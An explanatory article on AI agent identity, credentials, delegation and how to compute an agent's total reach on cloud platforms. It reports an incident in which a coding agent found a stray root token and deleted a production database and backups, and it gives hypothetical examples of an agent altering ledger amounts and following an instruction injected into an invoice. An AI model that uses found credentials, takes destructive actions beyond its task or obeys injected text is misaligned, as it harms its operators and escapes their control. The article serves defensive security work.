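# AI agent identity and credentials: what a role lets an agent reach, and how to detect drift in its behaviour

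## How an AI agent comes to hold authority

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step and ordinary software carries it out. Companies use agents to write and deploy code, answer customers and process documents. This work requires access to other systems, such as databases, mail servers and payment services. An agent gets that access by presenting a credential, such as a key or token, and can then use everything that credential allows, including things its owner never thought about. The subject of agent identity and credentials covers who an agent counts as when it makes a request, what it can reach, and how its owner can tell when it no longer does the job it was deployed for.

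Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, class agents as hybrid software. An agent consists of one or more language models, a memory, a set of tools and the environment in which the tools act. A tool is a function the program can run. Some tools only fetch information, for instance by searching or reading a file, while others change something, such as by sending an email or running a command. The model only produces text. When that text has the form of a tool call, the surrounding program uses credentials to execute it and feeds the result back to the model. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), stress that this loop may repeat many times before the agent returns an answer.

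### One call, from the model to the ledger

As a hypothetical example, a company's accounts department has an invoice agent. For each invoice a supplier sends, the agent finds the matching purchase in the company's ledger and marks that entry as matched. A run is one execution of the agent on one task, from start to finish.

A run begins when the program sends the model its instructions, a list of tools and the text of a new invoice. The model returns a line of structured text specifying a call to the ledger search tool with a purchase order number. Nothing has happened outside the process yet. The program reads the line, finds the tool and builds a network request to the ledger service. It adds a credential to the request without having to send it to the model. A credential is a key, token or certificate that a process presents to prove its identity or what it may do.

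Services still check requests much as Saltzer and Schroeder described in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They picture a wall around each protected object, with a door and a guard who checks that something the visitor holds matches something the guard knows. The ledger service first authenticates the request, which means establishing which principal is making it. A principal is any person, service or agent that a system can identify and grant permissions to. Saltzer and Schroeder also call it the unit of accountability. If the agent presents an employee's credential, the principal is the employee, and the service logs her name.

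The service then decides whether the principal may do what it has requested, a step called authorisation. It looks up the principal's role, a named set of permissions that a principal takes on while doing a job. Each permission allows one kind of operation on one resource or set of resources. The invoice agent's role has permissions to read incoming invoices, read ledger entries and update ledger entries. The search only requires permission to read the ledger, so the role allows it. The credential may also have a scope, which limits the services, resources and operations it can be used for. Both the role and the scope must allow a request. If the agent's token had the scope "ledger, read only", the search would succeed, but the agent would fail later when it tried to mark the entry, even though its role permits updates.

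The service checks the credential, the operation and the resource, but not the reason for the request or which tools the agent has. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes between what an agent can invoke, which depends on its available tools, and what it is allowed to do, which depends on authorisation. If a developer deletes the "update entry" tool, the agent loses a convenient way to make updates, but its role still allows them. Any remaining tool that can send an arbitrary request with the same credential can still make them.

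### Three routes by which authority arrives

The operator of a cloud server can attach a role to the machine, or to the container or runtime in which the agent runs. The platform then gives credentials to the processes there, usually short-lived ones that it renews automatically, so developers don't have to copy keys around. SPIFFE, one of the standards that Booth and colleagues are considering for agents, serves a similar purpose across platforms by issuing cryptographic identities to running software. The usual problem with attached roles is that several programs share one. If the invoice agent runs on a server whose role an administrator wrote for a nightly reporting job, the agent also holds the reporting job's permissions.

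Authority can also come from a user. An accounts clerk clicks "allow", and an authorisation server issues a token that lets the agent act for her, most often under the OAuth 2.0 standard. If the token carries all the scopes she holds, the agent can do anything she can in every later interaction, whatever the task. Auth0's *AI Agents Are Not Users* (2026) explains this problem in detail, though Auth0 sells identity software and the post ends by presenting its products. The arrangement is called delegation when the credential names both the user and the agent, and several protocols exist for it. It is called impersonation when the agent uses the user's own credential, so that the service cannot tell agent from user. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on identity practice in early agent deployments, describes impersonation as common, with people giving agents their own credentials or running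 them under their local user accounts.

The third route is a secret that someone left where the process can read it. NIST mentions configuration files, markdown files and logs as places where keys are often stored unencrypted. A plain API key, the string of characters a program uses to call a service, is not tied to a particular holder, so anyone who can read it can use it.

Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* relays an account by Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, he was using the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in a staging environment, a private area for testing. The agent hit a credential mismatch, searched through unrelated files, found a root-level API token and used it to delete the production database and the volume-level backups.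 Auth0 adds that the system prompt had forbidden destructive actions without approval, but a system prompt only guides the model, and no service enforces it.

According to this account, nobody had issued that token to the agent for its task, so a review of the agent's intended permissions would have missed the token. An agent's direct reach is the set of resources its own role lets it use. Its indirect reach is whatever it can get to through other roles, services or credentials that the role opens, and this is much harder to list.

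### Rules made for programs and for people

The basic rule for granting authority is Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user works with the smallest set of privileges needed to complete the job. This limits the damage an accident can do and leaves fewer programs to audit after a misuse. Permissions beyond what the task needs are called over-privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles, including this one, more as warnings than as absolute rules. A violation is a symptom of possible trouble that the designer should investigate.

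Working out the smallest set separately for each of several thousand employees, and again whenever one of them changes desks, is hopeless. Role-based access control was the practical answer. Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), in *Role-Based Access Controls*, objected to systems in which users could pass on access at their own discretion, since in many organisations the data belongs to the organisation and not to the user. In their scheme an administrator attaches permitted operations, which they call transactions, to job functions such as teller or pharmacist, and then makes people members of those roles. Write AR(s) for the role that subject s is currently using, RA(s) for the roles open to s, and TA(r) for the transactions that role r allows. A subject must have an active role to do anything, AR(s) must lie within RA(s), and

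exec(s, t) ⇒ t ∈ TA(AR(s)),

that is, s can execute transaction t only if the active role allows t. The arrow runs one way. A transaction on the role's list may still be refused, which leaves room for further restrictions, and the scope of a token is one of these.

Roles simplify the management of authorisation, as Ferraiolo, Cugini and Kuhn (1995) stressed. Ferraiolo and Kuhn observed that a role's transactions stay fairly constant while staff come and go, so the administrator mostly edits membership lists. But a role designed for a whole job grants more permissions than any single task within it needs. A clerk who spends the morning on one supplier's invoices holds permissions over every supplier's invoices all day. Firms tolerate the excess because training, a manager, the prospect of dismissal and, quite often, ignorance of what the account can do also restrain the clerk. Saltzer and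 Schroeder listed contracts and ignorance among the external mechanisms that can partly substitute for technical controls. Neither such ignorance nor the prospect of dismissal restrains a language model trained on public software documentation.

A program can also do harm with permissions that it needs. The classic case is in Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators gave it a licence to write files there. Users could choose a file to receive debugging output, and one of them chose the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the bills because its licence covered that directory. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, its own licence and its user's permissions, which it had no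 way to keep apart. His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. With capabilities, the user could not have sent output to the billing file without supplying a capability for it, which the user did not have.

Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) applies the story to AI agents. Suppose a supplier writes in the notes field of an invoice that all its open entries should be marked as matched. If the model follows the note, the ledger service receives a request from a valid principal for a permitted operation. The invoice agent is in a worse position than the compiler because the compiler received the file name as a separate input, while the model receives its owner's instructions and the supplier's text in one stream.

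### When the holder is an agent

Companies have for decades given credentials to unattended programs through service accounts, which are principals that represent a program instead of a person. According to Auth0, this mostly worked because the code behind the account is fixed. An auditor can read a payroll script and see which kinds of request it makes. If the account also has permission to delete the payroll table, that permission is unnecessary but goes unused, because no line of the script deletes the table.

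Ferraiolo and Kuhn relied on fixed code even more heavily. They defined a transaction as a procedure bound to particular data at design time. In their banking example, a teller making a deposit and a supervisor making a correction need the same read and write access to the same files. The two transactions differ in the procedure that runs and the values it writes to the log. If a model replaces the procedure, the read and write access is the only remaining limit on what it can do.

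An agent chooses its steps during the run, based on inputs that the developer never saw. Zhou and Zhang point out that the plan is often incomplete when someone grants the authority, because the agent may discover a resource or switch tools only after looking at intermediate results. Different paths to the same goal also need different permissions. Suppose the invoice agent receives a scan too blurred to read. It could look for an earlier copy among the incoming invoices, search the ledger by date and supplier, or send the scan to an outside text-recognition service. Any of these might finish the task, but the last one discloses a supplier's data to a third party, and whoever wrote the role did not anticipate a blurred scan.

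This applies to some agents much more than others. Kim and colleagues place workflows on a scale from a simple chatbot, through steps fixed by a developer, to steps the model defines as it goes. They expect the risk of hijacking to rise along that scale. An invoice agent is nearly as predictable as a script if its code always reads, searches and marks in that order and uses a model only to pick the best match. Anyone judging a deployment should find out early which kind of workflow it uses.

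The problem is only partly new. NIST treats shared passwords, long-lived keys and broad roles as old mistakes that agents make worse, and existing standards as the place to start. That seems right for credentials, but existing standards do not settle how to apply least privilege to a program whose needs nobody can list in advance. Booth and colleagues put that question to the public in February 2026. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has since released a summary of the replies and is still taking comments, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

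### Permission growth and behavioural drift

Roles rarely stay as they were first written. For example, an administrator might give the invoice agent's role permission to approve payments so that the accounts team can clear a backlog, and then never remove it. This is permission growth, which NIST calls by its older name, entitlements creep. The agent may behave as before, but it can now both vouch for invoices and release the money, the kind of powers that Ferraiolo and Kuhn wanted organisations to separate. Permission growth can do harm even when the program doesn't change. Hardy remarks that the compiler's code was correct when his colleagues wrote it and became wrong when they added the licence. Comparing last month's role with this month's will reveal the addition.

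Behavioural drift is a change in what an agent does that takes it away from its intended function, whether or not its permissions change. Suppose the invoice agent's role has stayed the same since its first day, but after an update to the underlying model it starts changing amounts in the ledger to make unmatched invoices match. Its permission to update ledger entries covers the amount as well as the match mark, so the service allows every call, and comparing its current role with the original shows no change. Detecting the drift requires comparing the agent's trace, which is the ordered record of a run's tool calls, arguments, results and resources touched, with a baseline of normal runs. If a narrower role had let the agent write only the match mark, its first attempt to change an amount would have returned an error and left the ledger unchanged.

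## Choosing whose identity the agent acts under

A company can narrow the invoice agent's role only if the agent has a role of its own. If the agent uses a clerk's credential, removing a permission from the agent also removes it from the clerk. The choice of identity also determines whose name appears in the ledger's log and what the company has to switch off when something goes wrong. There are four common arrangements.

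| Identity | What the agent can reach | Who appears in the ledger's log | How the company withdraws access |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk's own credential | Everything the clerk can reach | The clerk | Cancels her credential, which interrupts her work too |
| A service account shared by several programs | Everything any of those programs needs | The account | Replaces the secret in every program that uses it |
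| The agent's own identity | Whatever its own role allows | The agent, but not the person it worked for | Disables the agent alone |
| Delegation from a clerk | What the token allows, which the issuer can limit to permissions that both of them hold | The clerk and the agent | Stops issuing tokens to the agent and lets the existing ones expire |

### Borrowed and shared identities

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, notes that a credential used for impersonation can have a narrow scope or a short life. The company could give the agent a ten-minute token in the clerk's name that works only for the ledger. This would considerably reduce what the agent can reach, but the log would still name only the clerk.

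NIST objects to credential sharing mainly because it weakens accountability. Financial and health organisations need non-repudiation, meaning that whoever took an action cannot plausibly deny it later. If a clerk and an agent share a credential, the clerk can blame the agent for her own changes, and the company cannot show that she didn't make the agent's changes. NIST raises the same objection to agents that run on an employee's computer under her local account. These agents also inherit her broad access, are hard to keep in a central register, and encourage people to store static keys in local files. For agents that have to run locally, NIST suggests a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container.

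Amazon Web Services (AWS) describes how coding assistants end up with too much authority. A developer names a credential profile in a configuration file, and often picks an administrator profile she already has. That profile may let her delete any stored file because she is expected to recognise production data. The tool servers that AWS runs mark every request they pass on, so an administrator can write a policy that blocks deletions by the agent but still allows them by the developer. The log also shows which requests came through the tool server.

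But an assistant with access to a command line can run the delete command directly, which sends the request with the developer's credentials but without the mark. AWS acknowledges this gap and advises companies to rely on the permissions of the underlying role. A separate role that cannot delete files would prevent deletion either way, as long as the agent cannot also read the developer's credentials.

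Agents that operate a web browser cause a similar problem. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, an industry standards body, points out that these agents bypass the controls on a service's programming interface because they use the pages meant for people. If the invoice agent filled in the ledger's web form during a clerk's open session, it would impersonate her, whatever identity the company had registered for it.

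A shared service account keeps employees' names out of the log, but it does not distinguish one program from another. Microsoft warns that sharing secrets among agents erases accountability and makes revocation slow and incomplete. To revoke a shared secret, a company has to find and replace every copy without stopping the programs that still need access.

### The agent's own identity, with or without a user

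Microsoft recommends that companies give each agent a dedicated identity, a named human owner and a written statement of what the agent may do and why. South expects most companies to start with a form of this, a service account whose token also lists the agent's model, provider and version.

When several people share an agent that has its own dedicated identity, it can show them data they aren't allowed to see. Suppose a clerk is allowed to see only the northern suppliers, but the agent's role covers all of them. If she asks the agent about a southern supplier, the ledger returns the entry because the agent's role permits the request. The agent has become a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, without anyone attacking it. South advises companies to match an agent's permissions to those of the people who will see its output, but also notes that no popular protocol supports an agent shared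 by users with different permissions.

Delegation handles this case because it identifies the requesting clerk to the ledger, but it works only when a clerk has made a request. If the invoice agent processes the day's remaining invoices at three in the morning, no clerk is asking. The agent is acting on its own behalf, which Jones and colleagues class as neither delegation nor impersonation. It probably needs its own identity with a narrow role for the nightly batch, and delegation for work that a clerk requests. If it instead used one clerk's stored refresh token (a long-lasting credential with which a program can obtain new access tokens) every night, the log would attribute the batch to a clerk who had not requested it.

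### A delegated call, step by step

Suppose a clerk signs in and asks the agent to match one invoice. The agent's process first has to prove what it is. The company uses SPIRE, which implements the SPIFFE identity standard. SPIRE verifies the process using information about the company's infrastructure, then issues it a short-lived identity document and renews it automatically. The agent needs no stored password or key to get started.

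Next, the agent asks the company's authorisation server for a token exchange. Its request contains a subject token from the clerk's sign-in, which represents the clerk, and an actor token, which represents the agent. The actor token can be the agent's identity document if the server accepts that format. The request also names the ledger as the target service and lists the requested scopes. The server should also authenticate the program making the request, because otherwise anyone with a stolen token could exchange it for others.

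The authorisation server validates both tokens and applies the company's policy, such as whether this agent may act for accounts clerks at all. It can refuse, or grant less than the agent requested, in which case it must state the scope it granted. If it approves the request, it might return a token with these contents, which are invented:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://ledger.example.com",
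  "sub": "clerk-204",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://example.com/invoice-agent" },
  "scope": "ledger.read ledger.update",
  "iat": 1791363600,
  "exp": 1791363900
}
```

The "iss" field identifies the issuer, and "aud" (audience) identifies the service that may accept the token. The "sub" (subject) field identifies the user, and "act" (actor) identifies the agent. The last two fields give the times of issue and expiry in seconds since the start of 1970. This token lasts five minutes.

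The agent then sends the token to the ledger service with its search. The service checks the token's signature, audience, expiry time and scope, and writes both names to its log. Microsoft advises every later service in the chain to repeat such checks on each call, because a single service that trusts its caller without checking can undermine the security of the whole arrangement.

An older ledger may not support the "act" field. South describes a gateway that reads the new token, records both identities and swaps the token for the plain API key that the old service accepts. This works, but the company has to keep the gateway's log, because the ledger's log contains only the key.

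A company can use token exchange and still end up with impersonation. The actor token is optional, and the authorisation server decides whether to issue a token that names both parties. The worked example in the standard has no actor token. Anyone judging a deployment should therefore inspect a real token to see whether it names the agent.

Scopes need care too, because a request that lists several services and several scopes asks for every scope at every service. The invoice agent has to read invoices, read the ledger and update the ledger. A single request for

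{read, update} × {invoices, ledger}

covers four combinations, and the extra one would let the agent alter suppliers' invoices. Two separate requests avoid this.

Jones and colleagues also note that the exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If the company cancels the clerk's token, the ledger token usually keeps working until it expires. This is a strong reason to give tokens short lifetimes. The token in the standard's example lasts one minute.

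### Bearer tokens and tokens bound to a key

The invented token is a bearer token, so the ledger accepts it from anyone who presents it. A long-lived bearer token is much more dangerous than a five-minute one. NIST says agents add to the risk by carrying tokens and keys across networks, tools and other resources. It adds that people who deploy short-lived agents do not always realise that the agents' credentials should be equally short-lived.

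*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, specifies a way to tie a token to its holder. Spring's *OAuth 2.0 DPoP-bound Access Tokens*, a documentation page for a Java framework, explains the mechanism. The authorisation server binds each token it issues to the agent's public key. Whenever the agent uses the token, it must prove that it has the matching private key by sending a small signed message in a request header. A thief who copies the token from a log file cannot produce this message.

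In the PocketOS case, a coding agent deleted a database with a token it had found. Binding the token to a private key would have helped only if the agent had no access to that key, because an agent with both can use the token. DPoP also doesn't protect against the supplier who hides an instruction in an invoice, because the invoice agent makes the request itself and signs it correctly.

South cites FAPI, a set of OpenID Foundation rules that already requires bound tokens for high-risk services such as bank transfers. The company may have to meet these rules if it lets its invoice agent pay suppliers through a bank's interface.

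### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to tools and data. Its initial design had no authentication. MCP's *Authorization* (2026), part of the 28 July 2026 revision, sets out the current rules and still leaves authorisation optional. The rules apply to tool servers that the agent contacts over HTTP. A server that runs as a local process and communicates through standard input and output instead takes its credentials from its environment, which brings back the problems of local accounts.

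When an agent first contacts a protected tool server without a token, the server refuses the request and identifies the authorisation server to use. The refusal can include the scopes the request needs. The user approves access in a browser, and the agent's program receives a token. The program must name the tool server both when it asks for approval and when it collects the token. The tool server must reject any token that was not issued for it.

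The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also requires a tool server that calls another service to obtain a separate token for that call, and forbids it from forwarding the one it received. If the invoice agent's tool server forwarded its token, the ledger would have to accept tokens issued for other purposes, and an attacker might then be able to reach the ledger with a token stolen from any other tool. Dissanayaka's *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (2026) describes the July revision as a hardening pass that turned the lessons of audience confusion and confused-deputy failures into firm requirements. These requirements apply only to servers that implement authorisation.

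Even a compliant server can leave an agent with more authority than it needs. If the server's first refusal doesn't list the necessary scopes, the agent's program asks for every scope the server advertises. The protocol's designers intend the advertised list to be minimal, but a careless developer can put everything on it. When an agent later needs an extra scope, its program asks for a new token that combines the old scopes with the new one. An invoice agent that needed an extra scope for one unusual invoice would keep it for the ordinary invoices that follow, unless its operator discards the wider token.

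The Model Context Protocol requires tokens to be sent in the bearer format and recommends short lifetimes. It does not cover how the authorisation server works internally, so a company that wants the agent's name in the "act" claim has to arrange that itself.

### Passing authority on to another agent

Suppose the invoice agent receives a blurred scan and hands it to a text-recognition agent. The second agent needs to read one invoice and has no business in the ledger, so the permissions should shrink as the work moves along. Write E₀ for the clerk's permissions, Sᵢ for the permissions granted at step i, and Eᵢ for what the agent at that step can actually use. Then

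Eᵢ = Eᵢ₋₁ ∩ Sᵢ,

and no agent in the chain can use a permission that the one before it lacked. If the invoice agent mistakenly grants the text-recognition agent permission to approve payments, the grant has no effect, because the invoice agent had no such permission to pass on.

South calls this narrowing "scope attenuation". Token exchange can provide it if each agent asks the authorisation server for a narrower token before handing over a task. The company then keeps its policy in one place and can withdraw access more easily, but every handover takes an extra request. The standard allows narrower tokens but doesn't require them, so the narrowing depends on how the company has configured its server.

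Macaroons and Biscuits, two other token formats, let the holder create a more restricted copy without contacting the issuer. That suits large groups of agents that hand work to each other quickly. But copies are hard to revoke because the issuer may not know which ones exist, and South considers revocation in such chains largely unsolved. Limiting the number of operations a token allows partly addresses this. A token that allows a single read would be enough for the text-recognition agent, and a thief could do little with it even if the company took a day to notice.

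The service at the end of the chain also needs to check the whole path back to the clerk, not just the last agent. This is difficult if the text-recognition agent belongs to another company with its own authorisation server. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, as one attempt to carry the original authorisation along a chain of calls and narrow it on the way.

### Whether agents need new identity standards

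NIST argues for starting from existing standards because OAuth, SPIFFE and tightly scoped tokens for a single audience are available now and can evolve while companies use them. The Agentic AI Foundation gives this view some support, saying that the July changes to MCP introduced no fundamentally new authorisation concepts and only clarified how established ones apply.

South accepts that existing standards work well when the user is present and all the tools belong to one trust domain, meaning systems under a common identity provider and common policies. They may fall short when an agent works across organisations, continues for hours after the user has left, or serves several people at once. SPIFFE, for example, relies on knowledge of the infrastructure where a process runs, which another company doesn't have. Hushmesh, a company developing an alternative, adds in a comment under NIST's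 post that whoever accepts another organisation's agent also has to trust that organisation's staff, keys and policy systems, and that these dependencies accumulate as agents call one another.

A smaller gap exists even where everyone uses the same standards. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft specification by an individual author, McGuinness (2026) observes that the "act" field exists, but no specification defines a consistent way to represent a delegated actor across token formats or to state what kind of actor it is. Two products could both support delegation and still be unable to interpret each other's tokens. Closing this gap would require agreement on how to use OAuth, not a replacement for it.

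In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) propose giving each agent a decentralised identifier, which its holder creates from a key pair without asking any authority. The identifier would be tied to a hash of the model, a record of its behaviour and a responsible human. Anyone can copy an agent and start or retire it within seconds, and they argue that no central registrar can keep up with this across platforms that distrust one another. They assume an open system with no trusted intermediary, and their examples come from automated financial trading. An accounts department has a trusted intermediary, the employer, so the argument against central registration does not apply to the invoice agent.

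SPIFFE identifies the running container or machine, but not the model that produces the agent's decisions. If a model update led the invoice agent to start changing amounts in the ledger, its SPIFFE identity would stay the same. South would add the model and its version to the agent's identity, which is easy to do but depends on the supplier announcing every change. A hash of the model's weights is harder to fake, but a company that rents a model over a network usually can't access the weights to compute one.

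For an agent that stays inside one company, existing standards look sufficient if the company requires delegation and records the model version. The case for new standards is much stronger when agents from different companies hire each other. NIST's guidance is still at an early stage. In its post, NIST announces a further post on identity and authorisation principles for agent design, along with an online resource hub and formal publications. In the meantime, it refers companies to a draft report on token management, NISTIR 8587.

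### One lasting identity or one for each task

Microsoft recommends giving each agent a stable identity and limiting how long its permissions last, through short-lived tokens or temporary elevation. A company that does this has one owner to call, one role to review and one identity to disable for each agent. The stable identity also lets the company compare this month's runs with last month's, which it must do to detect drift.

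The argument for separate identities starts with agents that run for only a few minutes. A company with a large backlog might start twenty copies of the invoice agent at once. If they all share one identity and set of credentials, the log can't show which copy changed an entry, and anyone who steals a bearer token from one copy gets the same access as the rest. In one model South describes, each instance of an agent has its own globally unique identifier and can manage its own keys.

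Separate identities take a lot of work to clean up, however. South warns that cancelling a compromised agent's credentials is not enough if the agent is still registered and other systems still trust it, because someone may be able to revive it. With one identity per task, the company would have to remove thousands of registrations from every connected system without missing any.

Most of this disagreement goes away if the company keeps the agent's identity stable and identifies each run separately. AWS already supports something close to this, since a program can take on a lasting role under a session name and the log contains both. The invoice agent's token could include a run number, and the company could bind each run's token to a fresh key so that one copy of the agent couldn't use another's token. Separate identities make more sense where the tasks need different permissions. If the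 company also wants to automate payment approval, it should give that job to a second agent with its own identity, so that neither agent has both permissions.

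## Working out what a role lets an agent reach

Once the invoice agent has its own identity and role, the company can work out how much harm it could do. The agent's authority comes from its environment as well as its tools, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns, so a list of its tools is a poor guide. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) covers both sources by defining an agent's effective authority at a given moment as the set of operation–resource pairs that it can cause the deployment to perform, directly or through any credential or tool server in its reach.

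The company starts with the agent's own role, which determines what the agent can reach directly, and then follows every route from that role to another role, service or credential. The rules below are for AWS. Other clouds have their own rules, but the method is the same.

### Direct reach

On AWS, two kinds of policy can grant the invoice agent access. An identity-based policy is attached to the agent's role and lists the operations the role may perform. A resource-based policy is attached to a resource, such as a storage bucket, and lists who may use it.

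The remaining policies only set limits. A permissions boundary is AWS's name for a permission ceiling, which later grants to a role cannot exceed. A service control policy limits all the principals in an account, and a resource control policy limits what anyone can do with the account's resources. A session policy limits one set of temporary credentials. SpecterOps' *AWSHound* (2026), which introduces a free tool for mapping access on AWS, adds that different teams usually own these policies, so collecting them all takes some work.

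The company then adds up the grants, keeps only those that every limit allows, and removes anything that a policy explicitly denies:

direct reach = ((I ∪ R) ∩ B ∩ S ∩ O) − D

I stands for the identity-based grants, R for the resource-based grants to the role, B for the permissions boundary, S for the session policy, O for the organisation's service and resource control policies, and D for the explicit denies. If the company has not set one of the limits, that term drops out.

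AWS reaches its decisions one request at a time. According to AWS (2025), every request starts out denied, except those from the account's root user, and then goes through these checks:

1. AWS searches all the applicable policies for an explicit deny and refuses the request if it finds one.
2. The resource control policies must allow the request.
3. The service control policies must allow it.
4. A resource-based policy may grant it, and for some principals that settles the matter.
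5. If no resource-based policy has granted it, an identity-based policy must.
6. The permissions boundary, if there is one, must allow it.
7. The session policy, if there is one, must allow it.

In an example from SpecterOps, a deployment role's identity-based policy allows it to create functions, replace their code and pass roles to services. Passing a role means telling a service which role to run under, so the deployment role could apparently create a function that runs as an administrator. But its permissions boundary allows only the first two operations and some logging. The role can use only permissions that both policies allow, so it cannot pass roles or use this route to the administrator role. There is no explicit deny, so someone who read only the identity-based policy would report a route that doesn't exist. The role cannot write logs either, because a boundary doesn't grant permissions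 and the identity-based policy doesn't allow logging.

Resource-based policies cause most of the exceptions. When the agent's process takes on a role, AWS opens a session with its own identifier, and a bucket's policy can name either the role or the session. If it names the role, the boundary and the session policy still apply. If it names the session, only an explicit deny or one of the organisation's control policies can block the grant. A bucket policy that opens access to everyone and then uses a condition to select the role also escapes the boundary and the session policy. With Q for all such grants, the formula becomes

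direct reach = ((((I ∪ R) ∩ B ∩ S) ∪ Q) ∩ O) − D.

A reviewer who reads only the agent's role and its ceiling will miss everything in Q.

Other resources are stricter than the formula. A role's trust policy, which lists who may assume the role, must allow the agent. An encryption key's policy must also allow access, though it can do so by leaving the decision to the account's own policies. SpecterOps notes that if a bucket or function belongs to another account, both the agent's policies and the resource's policy must allow the request, whereas within one account either is enough.

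Some grants depend on facts that exist only when a request arrives, such as its source address or whether the user passed multi-factor authentication, so analysis done in advance cannot settle them. SpecterOps's tool keeps the grants it cannot rule out and drops the denies it cannot confirm. This overstates what a principal can reach, which is the safer error when judging a deployment. The tool attaches the conditions to each result so that a person can check them.

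A reviewer also needs to expand each wildcard into the operations and resources it matches. AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* includes a sample role for agents on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its agent hosting service. The sample lets an agent download container images from every repository in the account and call any foundation model in any region, which is far more access than an agent that runs from one image and uses one model needs.

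A session policy may not restrict an agent that can run code. AWS explains that an agent on AgentCore works under an execution role, which applies to everything it does, but that its program can request temporary credentials with a narrower session policy. According to AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, any code in the agent's virtual machine can fetch the execution role's own credentials from a local address, the metadata endpoint. If the invoice agent can run code there, it can get around its narrow session, so the company should leave S out of the calculation.

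### Indirect reach as a graph search

Indirect reach is easiest to calculate on a graph. The nodes are identities and resources, and an edge from one node to another means that whoever controls the first can use the second. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in agent systems, reports that graph-based methods define the scope of an action's impact as all the resource nodes a subject can access. Four kinds of edge matter most for agents.

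An agent may be able to reach more data by assuming another role. *TAC* (Hu and Khurshid, 2023) traces this route in the 2019 breach of the bank Capital One, which exposed the records of more than 100 million customers. The attacker controlled a server whose role had no direct permission to read the customer files but could assume a second role that could read them.

An agent may also invoke a service that runs under its own role. How much access this gives the agent depends on who chooses the code the service runs. A function with fixed code does only what its developer wrote, although a caller can still misuse it, as happened with Hardy's compiler. A code interpreter runs whatever the caller sends, so Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore* treats anyone who can invoke an interpreter as effectively able to assume its role. Permission to replace a function's code gives the same access to that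 function's role.

The third kind of edge leads from a stored secret to whatever the secret gives access to. If an agent can read a secret that is an API key, it can use the key to call another service, even though the permission looks like permission to read any other data. SpecterOps's tool records who can read secrets, but its search stops there because it never fetches their values. A company that knows what its secrets are for can add these edges itself.

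Finally, an agent may obtain the credential of the machine it runs on, usually from a metadata endpoint. The search should cover that credential's scope as well as the role behind it. On Google's Vertex AI, for example, Shparaga and Hasson (*Double Agent*, 2026) extracted a token whose scope blocked some operations that its role allowed.

The search itself is short:

```
function total_reach(agent):
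    seen = {agent}
    to_visit = [agent]
    while to_visit is not empty:
        node = remove one item from to_visit
        for each next_node in edges_from(node):
            if next_node is not in seen:
                add next_node to seen
                add next_node to to_visit
    return all the resources in seen
```

For an identity, `edges_from` returns the resources in its direct reach, the roles it may assume and any machine credential it can obtain. For an interpreter that the agent can invoke, it returns the interpreter's role, and for a secret, it returns whatever the secret opens. Each new role has its own grants, limits and denies, so the company has to repeat the direct-reach calculation for it. The `seen` set stops the search from looping forever when two roles can assume each other. If the program also records which node led to each new one, it can print the full route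 to any resource, which an administrator needs to fix unwanted access.

Some agents can also add edges to the graph, opening routes that a search of the current graph alone would miss. An agent with permission to attach policies can attach one to its own role, and one with permission to manage groups can add its user to a more powerful group. Hu and Khurshid reviewed more than 14,000 AWS operations to find all the ways permissions can spread from one identity to another, and sorted them into 219 templates. In 149 of these, the attacker changes what some other entity may do, for instance by updating a deployment so that a function runs under a different role. Their program applies every change the untrusted identity could make, recalculates who holds which permissions, and searches for a sequence of changes that ends with that identity holding the target permission.

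### The invoice agent's total reach

Suppose an invoice agent's role lets it read one invoice bucket, read and update one ledger table, invoke three code interpreters and read two secrets. Its direct reach is seven resources. The count includes the interpreters because the agent can use them, but leaves out roles, which are only routes to resources.

One interpreter's role can read 40 buckets, including the invoice bucket, and can assume another role that can write to five production services. The other two interpreters' roles can read only the invoice bucket. One secret is a key to the payments service, and the other gives no further access. None of the roles can change permissions, so the simple search is enough.

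| Where the access comes from | New resources | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own role | 1 invoice bucket, 1 ledger table, 3 interpreters, 2 secrets | 7 |
| The broad interpreter's role | 39 buckets, since the agent already reaches the invoice bucket | 46 |
| The role that the broad interpreter's role can assume | 5 production services | 51 |
| The other two interpreters' roles | None | 51 |
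| The payments secret | 1 payments service | 52 |

The agent can therefore reach 52 resources, although its own role covers only seven. Most of the excess comes from its permission to invoke the broad interpreter. If the company removes that permission, the agent can no longer reach that interpreter, 39 buckets or the five production services, which leaves seven resources. The agent needs only one interpreter to process invoices, so the company can also remove one of the remaining two. That leaves six resources: the invoice bucket, the ledger table, one interpreter, two secrets and the payments service.

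Removing the payments secret cuts off the agent's access to both the secret and the service, leaving four things it can reach. The company should also replace the key, because an earlier run may have copied it.

Removing a permission does not always reduce what the agent can reach. If the company had started by removing the agent's own permission to read the invoice bucket, the total would have stayed at 52, because all three interpreters can read that bucket. The company therefore has to run the search again after each change.

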